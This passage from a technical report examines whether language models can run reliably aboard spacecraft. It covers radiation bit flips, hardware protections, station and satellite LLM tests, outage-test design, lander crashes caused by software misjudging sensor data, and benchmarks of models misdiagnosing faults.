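The 4 GB model consists of 32 billion (3.2 × 10¹⁰) bits. Tedeschi and colleagues quote published upset rates that give a sense of how many might flip if nothing corrected them:

| Conditions | Upsets per bit per day | Upsets per day in 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | About 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 16 |
| Geostationary orbit, quiet Sun | 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | 149 |
| Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event | Up to 10⁻² | 320 million |

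At the middle rate of 149 a day, about 2,100 bits would flip in a 14-day conjunction. But that rate is for one commercial type of SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, in geostationary orbit and without error correction. A model's weights are usually stored in DRAM while the model runs and in flash when it is off. These store bits differently from SRAM and have different error rates, so the figure illustrates the scale of the problem but is not a forecast for a rover.

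The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. In 16-bit floating-point format, most bits determine a number's digits, and a few set its size by choosing a power of two. Flipping the highest of these exponent bits turns 0.5 into 32,768. A flip in a 4-bit integer causes a much smaller error. If the integer is multiplied by a scale of 0.1, the worst flip turns 0.2 into −0.6. But the scale itself is a floating-point number, and a flip there changes every weight in its group.

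### Flipping bits on purpose

To find out what such errors do to a language model's answers, researchers inject them into models running on GPUs, the graphics processors that run most language models on Earth. Three studies from 2026 placed the errors in different parts of the system:

- In January, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the values that individual processor instructions were using.
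- In June, Huang and colleagues flipped a single bit in either a stored weight or an intermediate result.
- In October, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped many stored bits at once, at error rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ per bit.

Chai and colleagues tested six models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. With one flipped bit, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced a different output. With eight, 85.6% did. If each error acted independently, the expected figure for eight would be 1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸, or 85.9%, so the increase is not evidence that several errors make each other worse.

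Most of the failures were crashes, usually because a flipped bit had made a memory address invalid. In a separate experiment with 3,000 single-error runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 cases of silent corruption. If that total covers all six models, the rate is about 1.1%. They counted any change in the output, even a single token that didn't affect the meaning, so dangerous cases would be rarer.

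In 89% of the silent cases, a number had changed, often enormously, as when a value of about 0.2 became 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the highest exponent bit silently corrupted the output in more than 23% of runs with the GPT-2 and Llama models, compared with less than 1% for the lowest bits. Engineers could therefore prevent much of the silent corruption by protecting a small share of the bits.

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 sets of questions and tasks. Averaged over the models, one bit flip lowered accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on tasks such as writing code. These averages include many flips that had no effect. Flipping the highest exponent bit cut Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 62.79%.

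The timing of the error also mattered. On multiple-choice questions, bit flips had the greatest effect while the model was producing its first token, which contained the answer, and almost none afterwards. A model that picks an action from a list could be vulnerable in the same way, because one token may determine whether it turns off the camera or leaves it running. In longer answers, Huang and colleagues found a few tokens at which an error was especially harmful, and they suggest that the reasoning depended on a particular number at those points.

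Wen and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to three models and programming problems to models from several families, all with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They sorted the corrupted outputs into gibberish, text that switched between languages, fluent answers with faulty logic, and answers that stopped too soon.

At low error rates, most corrupted answers were fluent but illogical. In mathematics, language drift and early stops appeared as the rate rose, and gibberish dominated at high rates. In programming, faulty logic dominated up to an error rate of 10⁻⁹, but above that all corrupted outputs were gibberish.

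Light damage may be more dangerous than heavy damage, because a format check rejects gibberish but passes a fluent answer that recommends the wrong regulator.

These proportions describe only the corrupted answers, so they don't show how often a given error rate corrupts an answer. The results at the lowest rates are also hard to interpret, because some of the faulty logic may be errors the model would have made without any bit flips. At a rate of 10⁻¹², an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits would contain a flipped bit in only about one trial in eight.

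At the geostationary SRAM rate, uncorrected weights would reach an error rate of 10⁻⁹ in about five hours. A quantized model might tolerate that better than the models Wen and colleagues tested, because Huang and colleagues found that integers recovered from bit flips better than any floating-point format they tried. With an error during the first token, Phi-3.5-mini scored 81.74% on BoolQ when one type of layer used 8-bit integers and 79.35% when every layer used 16 bits. Without errors, the same quantization lowered its score by about a point. These runs each had an error, which is far more than a real spacecraft would normally have, so error tolerance would rarely be a reason to quantize a model, whereas saving memory usually is.

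### Google's proton-beam test

Fault injection shows what happens after a bit flips, but not how often radiation flips bits in a real AI chip. Google published a test of this in November 2025. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Trillium TPU, one of Google's data-centre AI chips, in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while the chip ran AI workloads and memory tests. Google is considering such chips for groups of satellites in low Earth orbit.

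At 150 rad per year, a chip would receive 750 rad in a five-year mission. In testing, the chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times that amount. The rest of the chip kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failures. These results are encouraging for commercial hardware in low orbits, although only one chip received the highest dose.

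Soft errors occurred much sooner:

| Event | Average dose per event | Expected events per year at 150 rad |
|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption of a workload | About 17 rad | 9 |
| Memory error that the chip detected but could not correct | About 44 rad | 3.4 |
| Crash linked to the host computer's memory | 400 rad | 0.4 |
| Crash linked to the host computer's processor | 450 rad | 0.3 |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that if each inference took a second, about one in 3 million would contain an undetected error. They think this rate is probably acceptable for running models but are less sure about training them, since an undetected error could affect the rest of the training.

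A spacecraft that consulted a model only occasionally would run even less risk. At nine events a year, the chance of one occurring during a given 12-second answer is about 1 in 300,000. The three models in de Curtò and colleagues' test chose the wrong action in 11 of 30 cases without any radiation. On a chip like this one, in this orbit, the model's own mistakes would be a much greater danger than silent corruption.

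That conclusion doesn't automatically apply to a small accelerator on a deep-space mission. The TPU's main memory has error correction, which many cheaper boards lack. The estimate also assumes shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. The beam contained only protons, whereas cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, which deposit more charge along their path. A mission would need to test its own hardware with these heavier nuclei as well.

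### Protecting the stored weights

Weights can collect errors for as long as they stay in memory, and every later answer uses the damaged values. Error-correcting memory counters this by storing extra check bits. The design by Tedeschi and colleagues adds 7 check bits to each group of 32 data bits, which lets the hardware correct any single flipped bit in the group and detect any two. The check bits take up 22% more memory, so 4 GB of weights would need about 4.9 GB.

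If a second bit flips in the same group before the hardware has corrected the first, the original value is lost. Scrubbing guards against this by regularly reading through the memory and repairing single errors. At the geostationary SRAM rate, about two groups in the 4 GB model would have two flipped bits after a year without scrubbing. With a daily scrub, this would happen about once in 170 years. Reading 4.9 GB at 100 GB per second takes about 0.05 seconds, so scrubbing adds very little overhead while the memory is on.

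These estimates assume that bits flip independently. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, instead assume that about a third of particle strikes flip more than one bit, a figure from an earlier study's simulations. Memory designers can reduce the danger by placing neighbouring cells in different groups. An extreme solar event could still overwhelm the protection. At 10⁻² upsets per bit per day, more than 100,000 groups would collect two or more errors within an hour. The spacecraft would do better to turn the accelerator off and reload the model later.

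Ma and Bloom note that the commercial memory in small satellites typically has no error correction, and propose using software to repair corrupted neural network weights. They train a network so that its weights follow a regular mathematical pattern. When a weight departs sharply from the pattern, the software estimates its correct value from the undamaged weights.

In the researchers' simulations, networks using the repair method ran about 2.0 times as long as unprotected networks before their errors grew by 5%. With standard error correction, they ran about 1.6 times as long. The simulation included many multi-bit strikes, which made error correction less effective. The researchers tested only small networks that predict numbers, and they assumed that radiation wouldn't affect the scales for the weights. The method also has to be part of a network's training, so engineers couldn't simply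 apply it to an existing language model.

There is a simpler remedy for a model that runs only occasionally. DRAM loses its contents without power, so the software has to reload the weights each time the accelerator starts. It can then compare the file's checksum, a short number computed from all the data, with the value engineers recorded before launch, and load a spare copy if the two differ. Storing two copies takes 8 GB, which is more practical than sending a replacement. Transmitting 4 GB takes almost six days at 64 kilobits per second, the rate in de Curtò and colleagues' example of a Mars link, and is impossible during an outage.

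### Protecting the calculation

Correct weights don't prevent errors in the processor's calculations. The traditional protection is triple redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit do the same calculation and a voter takes the majority result. This corrects an error immediately but requires at least three times the chip area and about three times the power. With only two copies, the system can detect an error but can't determine which result is right, so it has to repeat the calculation.

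Safe-NEureka, an accelerator designed by Tedeschi and colleagues, uses these methods selectively. Only its controller, about a tenth of its area, has triple redundancy. Its arithmetic units are split into halves, which work on different data when the task can tolerate an occasional error, such as sorting cloudy images from clear ones. For critical tasks, both halves do the same calculation, one slightly after the other so that a single disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way. If the results differ, the hardware repeats only that part of the calculation.

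| | Fast mode | Redundant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of speed | 5% | 48% |
| Loss of energy efficiency | 11% | 53% |

(The comparison is with the unprotected accelerator on one common type of layer.)

The protection makes the accelerator 15% larger. In a simulation of 100,000 random faults for each type of layer, 6.5% to 7.6% of the faults caused a wrong result in the unprotected design, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% in redundant mode. The designers tested the design with small image-recognition layers and have not yet reported a manufactured chip. The accelerator's cluster has 128 kilobytes of shared memory, about 1/30,000 of what the 4 GB model needs.

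Still, the approach might suit language models. Safe-NEureka is slower in redundant mode because half of its arithmetic units are used to check the other half. A language model writing an answer spends most of its time loading weights from memory, so duplicating the arithmetic might slow it down much less. The check would miss errors already present in the weights, because both halves receive the same weights and would produce the same wrong result. The design relies on error-correcting memory to prevent such errors.

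Software can provide some of the same protection on ordinary chips. Huang and colleagues suggest producing the first token twice and starting again if the two differ. In their tests, this caught 82.2% of the errors that lowered accuracy and delayed the first token by 3.4%. They also found that adding checksums to the most vulnerable matrix multiplications avoided 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering less than a third of the arithmetic. But both methods, like Safe-NEureka's two halves, use the same stored weights for the calculation and the check.

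During a long outage, a spacecraft would have time to generate the answer twice, reloading the weights from verified storage in between. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this would take about 40 seconds and 0.33 watt-hours, including both loads. The software would need to turn off random sampling so that the same input normally gives the same output. If the answers still differed, the software could run the model a third time or put the spacecraft in safe mode, and engineers could replay the decision on Earth once contact returned. Repeating the run would not reveal that the model had misdiagnosed the fault, because it would produce the same wrong answer each time.

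## Tests on space stations and satellites

Space stations can house the commercial computers that language models need. Since 2024, companies and space agencies have run language models on two stations and on satellites, and researchers have used smaller neural networks to help steer a robot inside the International Space Station (ISS). As far as their developers have reported, the language models in orbit only answered questions. Any AI whose output moved hardware either wasn't a language model or ran on Earth.

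### Why developers use stations

A space station has tens of kilowatts of solar power, cooling equipment, shielding, a fast link to Earth through relay satellites, and room for large computers. Spaceborne Computer-2, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built for the ISS, has servers, Nvidia graphics cards and 130 terabytes of flash memory, according to ITdaily's *Meta Develops ‘Space Llama’ AI for ISS Space Station*. The flash memory could hold more than 30,000 copies of a 4 GB language model.

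Astronauts can also restart a computer or replace a part. NASA keeps three Astrobee robots on the ISS. They are cubes about 30 centimetres wide that use fans to fly through the cabin. Commercial memory cards failed in the robots and their docking station, so astronauts had to make several repairs in orbit. The same failure could have ended an experiment on a rover, where nobody can replace a card.

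Testing in orbit also reveals problems that ground tests miss. The first Int-Ball, a camera robot that Japan's space agency JAXA sent to the ISS in 2017, worked poorly near ventilation ducts because its fans were too weak. The fans on its successor, Int-Ball2, produce at least 20 times as much thrust.

### Answering astronauts' questions

In July 2024, the consulting firm Booz Allen began running a language model on Spaceborne Computer-2. Two of its employees wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the main purpose was to prove a language model could operate in space.

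The application retrieved passages from manuals, and the model used them to answer questions. To save power, the designers had the application look up words in an inverted index instead of comparing meanings, according to Booz Allen's *Deploying a Large Language Model in Space*. An inverted index records where each word occurs, like the index of a book. Searching it takes little computing, but a search for "leak" could miss an instruction about "loss of pressure" unless someone has linked the two terms.

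Booz Allen reported that its team repeated the experiment four times with new questions and got repeatable responses. That suggests the software was stable, but the company did not say how many answers were correct.

On 24 April 2025, the company tested a successor called Space Llama on the same computer. Space Llama is a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.2, trained further to answer questions about space. Reim reports in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station* that the test verified the system as "fully functional" and put it at level 8 of the nine-level technology readiness scale. On NASA's version of the scale, level 8 means a finished system has passed its tests, and level 9 means it has worked in a real mission. The rating describes the system's maturity and gives little indication of how often its answers are right.

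Booz Allen also claims that built-in safeguards guarantee Space Llama "will never hallucinate", or make up information. The company says its improvements eliminated all false responses, but it does not say how many questions it asked or how it judged the answers, so the claim is impossible to assess. Space Llama lists the sources for each answer, which lets an astronaut check an instruction before following it, but an uncrewed spacecraft would have nobody aboard to do that.

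Wukong AI has a similar job on China's Tiangong station. A cargo craft delivered it in July 2025, along with dedicated computing hardware. The day before a spacewalk in August, two astronauts asked Wukong for their work schedule. It replied with a checklist of preparations and links to relevant files, according to China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong*. China Daily (2025) reported that one of the astronauts called the content "highly comprehensive". The developers cite positive feedback from the crew and a month of stable operation, but give no error rate.

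Wukong has one model on the station and another on the ground, and reports differ on how the two models divide the work. A staff member at China's astronaut training centre told China Daily that the orbiting model solves critical and complex challenges. China in Space reports that in-depth analysis takes place on the ground because it needs more computing power than the station has. If so, the crew would lose the more capable model during a communications outage. Asking the station's model the same questions with and without help from the ground would show how much difference this makes.

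A crew might also need medical advice while out of contact. In August 2025, NASA and Google described an Earth-based trial of an AI assistant for the crew member responsible for medical care. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, tested it on three practice cases. They scored its diagnostic accuracy at 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain. The trial version ran on Google's cloud, so a crew couldn't have used it without a link to Earth.

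### Robots that acted on AI output

In July 2025, an astronaut on the ISS used CIMON, a ball-shaped talking assistant that Airbus and IBM developed for the German Space Agency, to direct another robot, Int-Ball2. Operators in Japan normally control Int-Ball2. They often need one to three minutes to send it a simple command and check the result, which is slow for working alongside an astronaut.

In this experiment, called ICHIBAN, JAXA astronaut Takuya Onishi told CIMON to have Int-Ball2 look for hidden objects, including a hammer and a Rubik's Cube. ActuIA's *Mission ICHIBAN* reports that CIMON sent each of Onishi's commands to an AI server on Earth, which interpreted it and sent back an instruction. CIMON forwarded the instruction to Int-Ball2, which flew through its module and sent pictures to CIMON's screen.

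The AI therefore controlled a robot based on its interpretation of Onishi's words, although he chose the task and watched the result. The AI ran on Earth, so the system would have stopped working as soon as the station lost contact.

Two other experiments in 2025 ran neural networks, neither of them generative AI, aboard an Astrobee robot. In *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) used one to speed up a conventional path planner. The planner starts with a guess, usually a straight line, and repeatedly improves it until the path meets limits on speed, thrust and distance from obstacles. The network supplied a better first guess, known as a warm start. The researchers trained it on about 13,000 paths that the planner had calculated in simulation.

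Astrobee flew 18 trajectories on 13 February 2025, some of them around virtual obstacles, while operators stood by to take over. The table gives the average number of planning steps and the computing time.

| Type of path | Straight-line guess | Network's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Movement without rotation | 2,096 steps, 8.3 s | 2,357 steps, 8.9 s |
| Movement with rotation | 634 steps, 2.6 s | 254 steps, 1.1 s |
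| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 steps, 14.3 s | 2,106 steps, 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 steps, 11.2 s | 3,065 steps, 12.7 s |

The network saved at least half of the steps on rotations and familiar obstacles, but it didn't help with unfamiliar ones. Its first guess for those often went through the obstacle, and the planner had to repair it. A bad guess therefore added planning time but didn't send the robot along an unsafe path.

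Banerjee and colleagues write that the final path was the same with either guess. However, their figures for control effort differ in the tests with obstacles. With the network's guess, the effort was 32% lower for familiar obstacles and 12% higher for unfamiliar ones, so the guess apparently influenced the path. The planner only ensured that the path stayed within its limits.

Conventional software could repair or reject a language model's suggestions in the same way, but checking them against limits can't show whether a diagnosis is right.

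The other network controlled Astrobee more directly. It replaced the robot's normal controller and determined the force and torque that the fans should produce. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and reported the work in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025).

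On 27 May 2025, the robot undocked, turned, moved forward and tried to dock again, all in about seven minutes. The first attempt failed, possibly because the robot's position estimate was wrong. When its position error passed a preset threshold, the software switched back to the normal controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started another attempt, and the robot docked during a loss of signal.

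This test came closest of the station tests to AI control during an outage. But a person had decided to try again, and the network only had to complete a short manoeuvre of a kind it had practised. The network was also less accurate than the normal controller in a simulation of the ISS. The automatic switch may be more useful evidence for future missions than the successful docking, because it kept the robot safe without anyone's help, although the researchers could not determine what had gone wrong.

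### Language models on satellites

A satellite is a harder test for commercial hardware than a space station because it has no crew to replace parts. In November 2025, the American company Starcloud launched its Starcloud-1 satellite with an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. The following month, the company reported that the satellite had run Gemma, an open language model from Google, and had trained a very small model on the works of Shakespeare. This showed that the chip could run and train models in orbit, but neither task involved operating the satellite.

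In January 2026, the Chinese company GuoXing Aerospace announced that it had sent Alibaba's Qwen3 model to its computing satellites, the first 12 of which it launched in May 2025. Operators transmitted questions from Earth and received answers within two minutes, according to Xinhua's *China's tech firm deploys AI model in orbit* (2026). That time includes transmission in both directions, so it isn't a measure of the model's speed alone. GuoXing didn't say which version of Qwen3 it used, and the versions range from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters.

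GuoXing's test fits its plan to have 2,800 computing satellites by 2035. Every question in the test depended on a working link. During an outage, a model would have to react to telemetry without anyone asking it a question, which is a different task even on the same hardware.

The Chinese company Zhongke Tianta put a lightweight version of its Huashan model on Chenguang-1, a test satellite launched on 24 July 2026. The model is meant to monitor the satellite, diagnose faults, warn of likely failures and write health reports, according to 李 (2026) in the *China Science Daily* newspaper article *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空*.

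That article appeared three days after launch, so it describes the developer's plans rather than results. It is also unclear whether Huashan can carry out repairs. The company claims the system can handle problems in a "complete closed loop", but the functions it lists are monitoring, diagnosis, assessment and warning. To show that Huashan is useful, the company would need to report its false alarms and missed faults alongside those of ordinary monitors using the same telemetry. This comparison matters because the language models that Liu and colleagues tested did little better than guessing when a fault involved several signals.

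The company also plans to continue training Huashan in orbit, so the model could gradually become different from the one engineers tested on the ground. *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations* (Anderson and Simske, 2025) recommends limiting how much such a system can change and logging its updates so that engineers can reverse them.

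### Claims to be first

Developers have described most of these tests as a first of some kind.

| Date | Claimed first | What the AI's output controlled |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Language model in space (Booz Allen, "believed to be") | Nothing |
| February 2025 | Machine-learning-based control on the ISS (Banerjee and colleagues) | First guess for a robot's path |
| April 2025 | Space Llama's combination of hardware and software beyond Earth (Meta, "believed to be") | Nothing |
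| May 2025 | Reinforcement-learning control of a free-flying robot in space (Chapin and colleagues, "to our knowledge") | The robot's force and torque |
| July 2025 | Direct collaboration between assistant robots from different space agencies (IBM) | A camera robot, through a server on Earth |
| August 2025 | Large AI model on China's space station (China Daily) | Nothing |
| January 2026 (announced) | General-purpose large model sent to a working satellite constellation (GuoXing) | Nothing |

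The claims to be first are mostly compatible because each is narrow. GuoXing's announcement came almost 18 months after Booz Allen's and several weeks after Starcloud's, so its claim depends on the word "constellation". Social Media Today quotes Meta's claim about Space Llama, but Booz Allen had run a language model on the same computer nine months earlier.

JAXA and IBM make different claims about the robot experiment. The title of JAXA's *World's First Successful Collaboration Between Different Types of Robots* (2025) claims a first for any two types of robot on the ISS, although Int-Ball2 had filmed an Astrobee at work in 2024. IBM's *German, Japanese Space Agencies Achieve Robotics Milestone Aboard International Space Station* (2025) makes a narrower claim, which is easier to defend because the two robots exchanged commands and images directly.

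No language model in the table controlled anything while running in orbit. Until someone reports a test in which one does, the time language models have spent operating in orbit is evidence about hardware and software, not about the quality of their decisions.

### What station tests leave out

Both stations orbit low enough for Earth's magnetic field to deflect much of the radiation that would reach a spacecraft in deep space. A computer that works on the ISS for a year could still have more errors on the way to Mars. Stations also have plenty of power, so a successful test there doesn't show that a rover with a low battery would have enough power to run the same model.

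Tests near Earth are also limited because astronauts there rarely need a machine's advice. *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, by Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson, draws on interviews with three astronauts and 12 spaceflight experts. One instructor thought that a crew on an ISS spacewalk would always prefer to talk to the person in mission control they had trained with. For missions farther away, interviewees wanted an assistant that works without a link to Earth, and an engineer said that equipment in space has to work "ten times out of ten".

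If Space Llama gives a wrong instruction and an astronaut notices, the repair may still succeed, and the error would not appear in a record of successful repairs. Developers therefore need to score the model's original answer separately from what the crew did with it. None of the published results from the language model tests include such a score.

The answers in tests so far have been fairly easy to check. For example, an astronaut who asks for a schedule can compare the answer with the official document. But when a fault has several possible causes, there may be no document with the right answer, and the model has to choose the safest action before anyone knows the cause.

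### Simulating an outage

A station's crew and constant link make it unlike a spacecraft out of contact, but they also make it a safe place to simulate an outage. Anderson and Simske recommend simulating communication blackouts on the ground. For tests in space, they suggest first running an AI in parallel with people or existing software, without letting it control anything, and comparing its decisions with those of people. They propose the ISS as one place for such trials. Combining these ideas would give a test along the following lines:

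1. Engineers choose a model, its instructions and its manuals, and make no further changes, just as they would have to before a real outage.
2. They cut the link between the model's computer and Earth for two weeks. The station keeps its own link, so the test doesn't endanger the crew.
3. The computer receives a copy of the station's telemetry. Serious faults are rare, so software adds recorded or simulated ones to the copy. It leaves long periods unchanged so that researchers can count false alarms.
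4. The model decides whether something is wrong and what to do. Software records each decision and the time, but doesn't execute it.
5. Flight controllers on Earth handle the same cases with the same information, without seeing the model's decisions. The station's existing fault protection also runs on the altered telemetry, in simulation.

Specialists would then judge all the decisions without knowing which came from the model. Counting how often the model agrees with the controllers would not be enough, because experienced controllers sometimes disagree with each other, and some disagreements matter far more than others. Leaving an instrument off for an extra day means missing some observations, while leaving a heater off could destroy equipment.

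Test cases should include faults for which the right response is to enter safe mode or do nothing. In de Curtò and colleagues' ten scenarios, the most cautious option was never correct. Comparing the model with the fault-protection software already aboard would also show whether it adds anything.

It takes many cases to show that a model rarely makes dangerous choices. If it makes none in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 100 cases, the upper limit is 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a dangerous choice. Most would have to come from simulations on Earth, and the station test would check whether the model behaves similarly with real telemetry and hardware.

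A more basic weakness of the test is that the model's decisions do not change the telemetry it receives. If the model switched off a cooling pump that the controllers left running, the next telemetry would still show the pump running, and the model might respond as if its command had failed. The researchers could score the first decision but would learn little about how the model handles a series of decisions, and a real outage could involve dozens.

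Sending the model's commands to a digital twin would partly solve this problem. The twin would calculate how the station would have responded and supply the next set of readings, so a bad decision could lead to further trouble. But the twin might not reproduce an unexpected fault correctly.

Eventually, researchers would have to let a model carry out some decisions on real equipment. Anderson and Simske suggest early tests on an uncrewed cargo vehicle, where the AI would have no control authority and people would interact with it from the ground. A cargo craft that has finished its delivery and left the station could also suit a test with limited control. The model could manage a heater or a camera for several days without contact, and operators could still take over if something went wrong.

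## How an unchecked onboard decision goes wrong

The Mars lander Schiaparelli crashed in 2016 and the Moon lander Hakuto-R crashed in 2023 because their software misinterpreted readings from sensors that hadn't failed. The software was conventional, and neither lander carried a language model. If a model mismanaged a heater on a cargo craft near Earth, operators could take over, but they couldn't do that for Schiaparelli and didn't do it in time for Hakuto-R. The investigations of both crashes show step by step how a wrong conclusion led to an irreversible action.

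### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to test a landing on Mars. On 19 October 2016, the lander opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound and began to swing. Software tracked its orientation by adding up measurements of how fast it was turning. The lander briefly turned faster than its sensor could measure, and the sensor signalled that it had reached its limit.

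According to *ExoMars 2016*, the report of ESA's inquiry (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the software assumed a steady turn at the maximum rate while the signal was on, although the lander was swinging back and forth. Engineers had expected the signal to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted about a second. By then the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is almost upside down.

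A radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted it to altitude:

h = r cos θ

where r is the measured distance and θ is the estimated angle between the axis and the vertical. For a lander hanging upright, θ is close to zero and h is about the same as r. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would give an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres.

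| Seconds after the parachute opened | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 | The rotation sensor reaches its limit |
| 56 | The radar switches on and measures distance correctly |
| 83 | Software starts navigating by the radar |
| 86 | The lander drops its back shell and parachute |
| 88 | The thrusters start |
| 91 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 kilometres up |
| 125 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

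The software detected a conflict between the radar data and its other estimates. But its designers had assumed that any conflict would come from a radar fault, and the program did not check whether the orientation was wrong. Because the lander couldn't land without the radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar data anyway after a few seconds.

A negative altitude satisfied both the condition for releasing the parachute and the condition for stopping the thrusters. The thruster condition compared the lander's combined kinetic and potential energy with a threshold. The thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The computer also switched on equipment meant for use after landing.

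Live telemetry would not have let anyone on Earth intervene in time. A signal from Mars took 9 minutes and 47 seconds to arrive that day, according to ESA's *We're listening* (2016), so Schiaparelli had crashed more than seven minutes before Earth could detect its parachute opening. A person orbiting Mars would have had about 30 seconds between the first radar reading and the release of the parachute, which might be long enough to notice an impossible altitude but hardly long enough to find the cause and send a correction.

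The lander had to correct the error itself, and the inquiry concluded that it could have. Its radar was receiving echoes from the ground, so it couldn't have been upside down, and software could have used those echoes to recalculate most of its orientation. Tolker-Nielsen recommends very simple checks, for instance that altitude can't be negative or fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second.

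### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft in the Moon's Atlas crater on 25 April 2023. The lander estimated its altitude with motion sensors and compared the estimate with readings from a laser rangefinder. The two matched until the lander crossed the crater's rim. The ground there drops by about 3 kilometres, so the rangefinder's reading rose sharply.

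ispace (2023) found that the software took this jump for a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. The software's own estimate fell to zero while the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander kept descending on its engine at roughly 1 metre per second, a speed at which the remaining distance would have taken 83 minutes. When the propellant ran out, it fell.

The company's chief technology officer called the filter a deliberate choice to protect the lander from a broken sensor, SpaceNews reports. In June 2025 ispace lost a second lander, this time because of a real fault in the rangefinder hardware. The rangefinder produced no altitude reading until the lander was less than half a mile up, according to Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*.

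The company failed to test the filter properly on the terrain the lander would cross. It had first planned to land on a plain with few craters. According to Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, it did its extensive testing for that site and chose the final one only a month before launch.

A person watching live telemetry had a slim chance of saving the HAKUTO-R lander, because signals take little time to reach the Moon and the link worked until the crash. *Analysis of HAKUTO-R Spacecraft Landing on the Moon, 2023-Apr-25*, by Cardona, Estévez and colleagues (2023), a group that included radio amateurs, reconstructs the descent from changes in the signal's frequency. It reports 199 seconds in which the engine seemed to roughly balance gravity, then 88 seconds of free fall.

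It isn't clear how much of the 199 seconds came after the lander crossed the crater's rim. If controllers could see the rejected readings, they might have realized that the lander was far too high. They would then have needed a prepared command to make the software accept the rangefinder again, and no command could have helped once free fall began. The lander would also have needed enough propellant to descend quickly and brake. Covering 5 kilometres in 199 seconds requires an average of 25 metres per second.

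On both landers, the software received conflicting information from two sources, and designers had decided years earlier which one it would disregard. A language model could in principle weigh the evidence at the time, but it can also fail in ways that a fixed filter can't.

### Convincing explanations for wrong diagnoses

*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* tested how well language models diagnose an unexpected fault in a simulated underwater vehicle. A weight inside the vehicle slid forward and pulled its nose down. No sensor measured the weight's position, so the models had to infer the problem from its effects. In 480 trials, four models ranked the likely causes and decided whether to continue the mission or abort it by dropping ballast.

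OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed the real cause among its top three in 85% to 90% of trials, depending on the prompt. Three smaller models, with roughly 12 to 20 billion parameters, did so in 10% to 78% of trials. The weaker ones often named the elevator, the tail surface that controls pitch, as the cause, although the telemetry showed it moving as commanded.

A jammed elevator is a sensible explanation for a vehicle that won't level out, so anyone who read only the diagnosis would have little reason to doubt it. A model that acted on it might try to work around an elevator that was working properly and fail to address the real problem.

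A model may also guess when it should report that it can't answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for a person's birthday, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. The paper argues that the way developers train language models would produce such errors even if the training data contained none. Repeating the question exposed the guessing in this case because the answers differed, but in de Curtò and colleagues' fault scenarios, the models mostly repeated their wrong answers, with almost as much confidence as they had in their right ones.

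### Unfamiliar situations and changes in wording

It's hard to prove that a situation was missing from a commercial model's training, because companies seldom publish the data. But researchers can test whether a model follows an unusual constraint or falls back on a familiar pattern. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) does this with questions unrelated to space. In one task, models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families had to pick the scientist who matched a full description. Across 2,925 questions, the error rate in one version of the task ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

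The paper attributes such errors to a common association outweighing a detail in the prompt, even when the model has the facts it needs. The questions were designed to provoke these errors, so the error rates don't predict performance in ordinary use. But a spacecraft fault can lead to the same kind of error. For example, turning towards the Sun is the usual remedy for a low battery, and a model might recommend it despite a note in the prompt that one instrument can't survive direct sunlight.

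The underwater tests contain a similar trap. The sliding weight moved the vehicle's centre of gravity forward by either 5 millimetres, which the elevator could counteract, or 50, which it couldn't. The weight shifted either in level flight or during a planned descent. Each figure in the table is the share of correct decisions in 30 trials.

| Fault and correct decision | GPT-5.5 | Nemotron Nano | gpt-oss | Gemma 4 |
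|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift in level flight: continue | 93% | 3% | 53% | 0% |
| Small shift in descent: continue | 90% | 7% | 27% | 0% |
| Large shift in level flight: abort | 100% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
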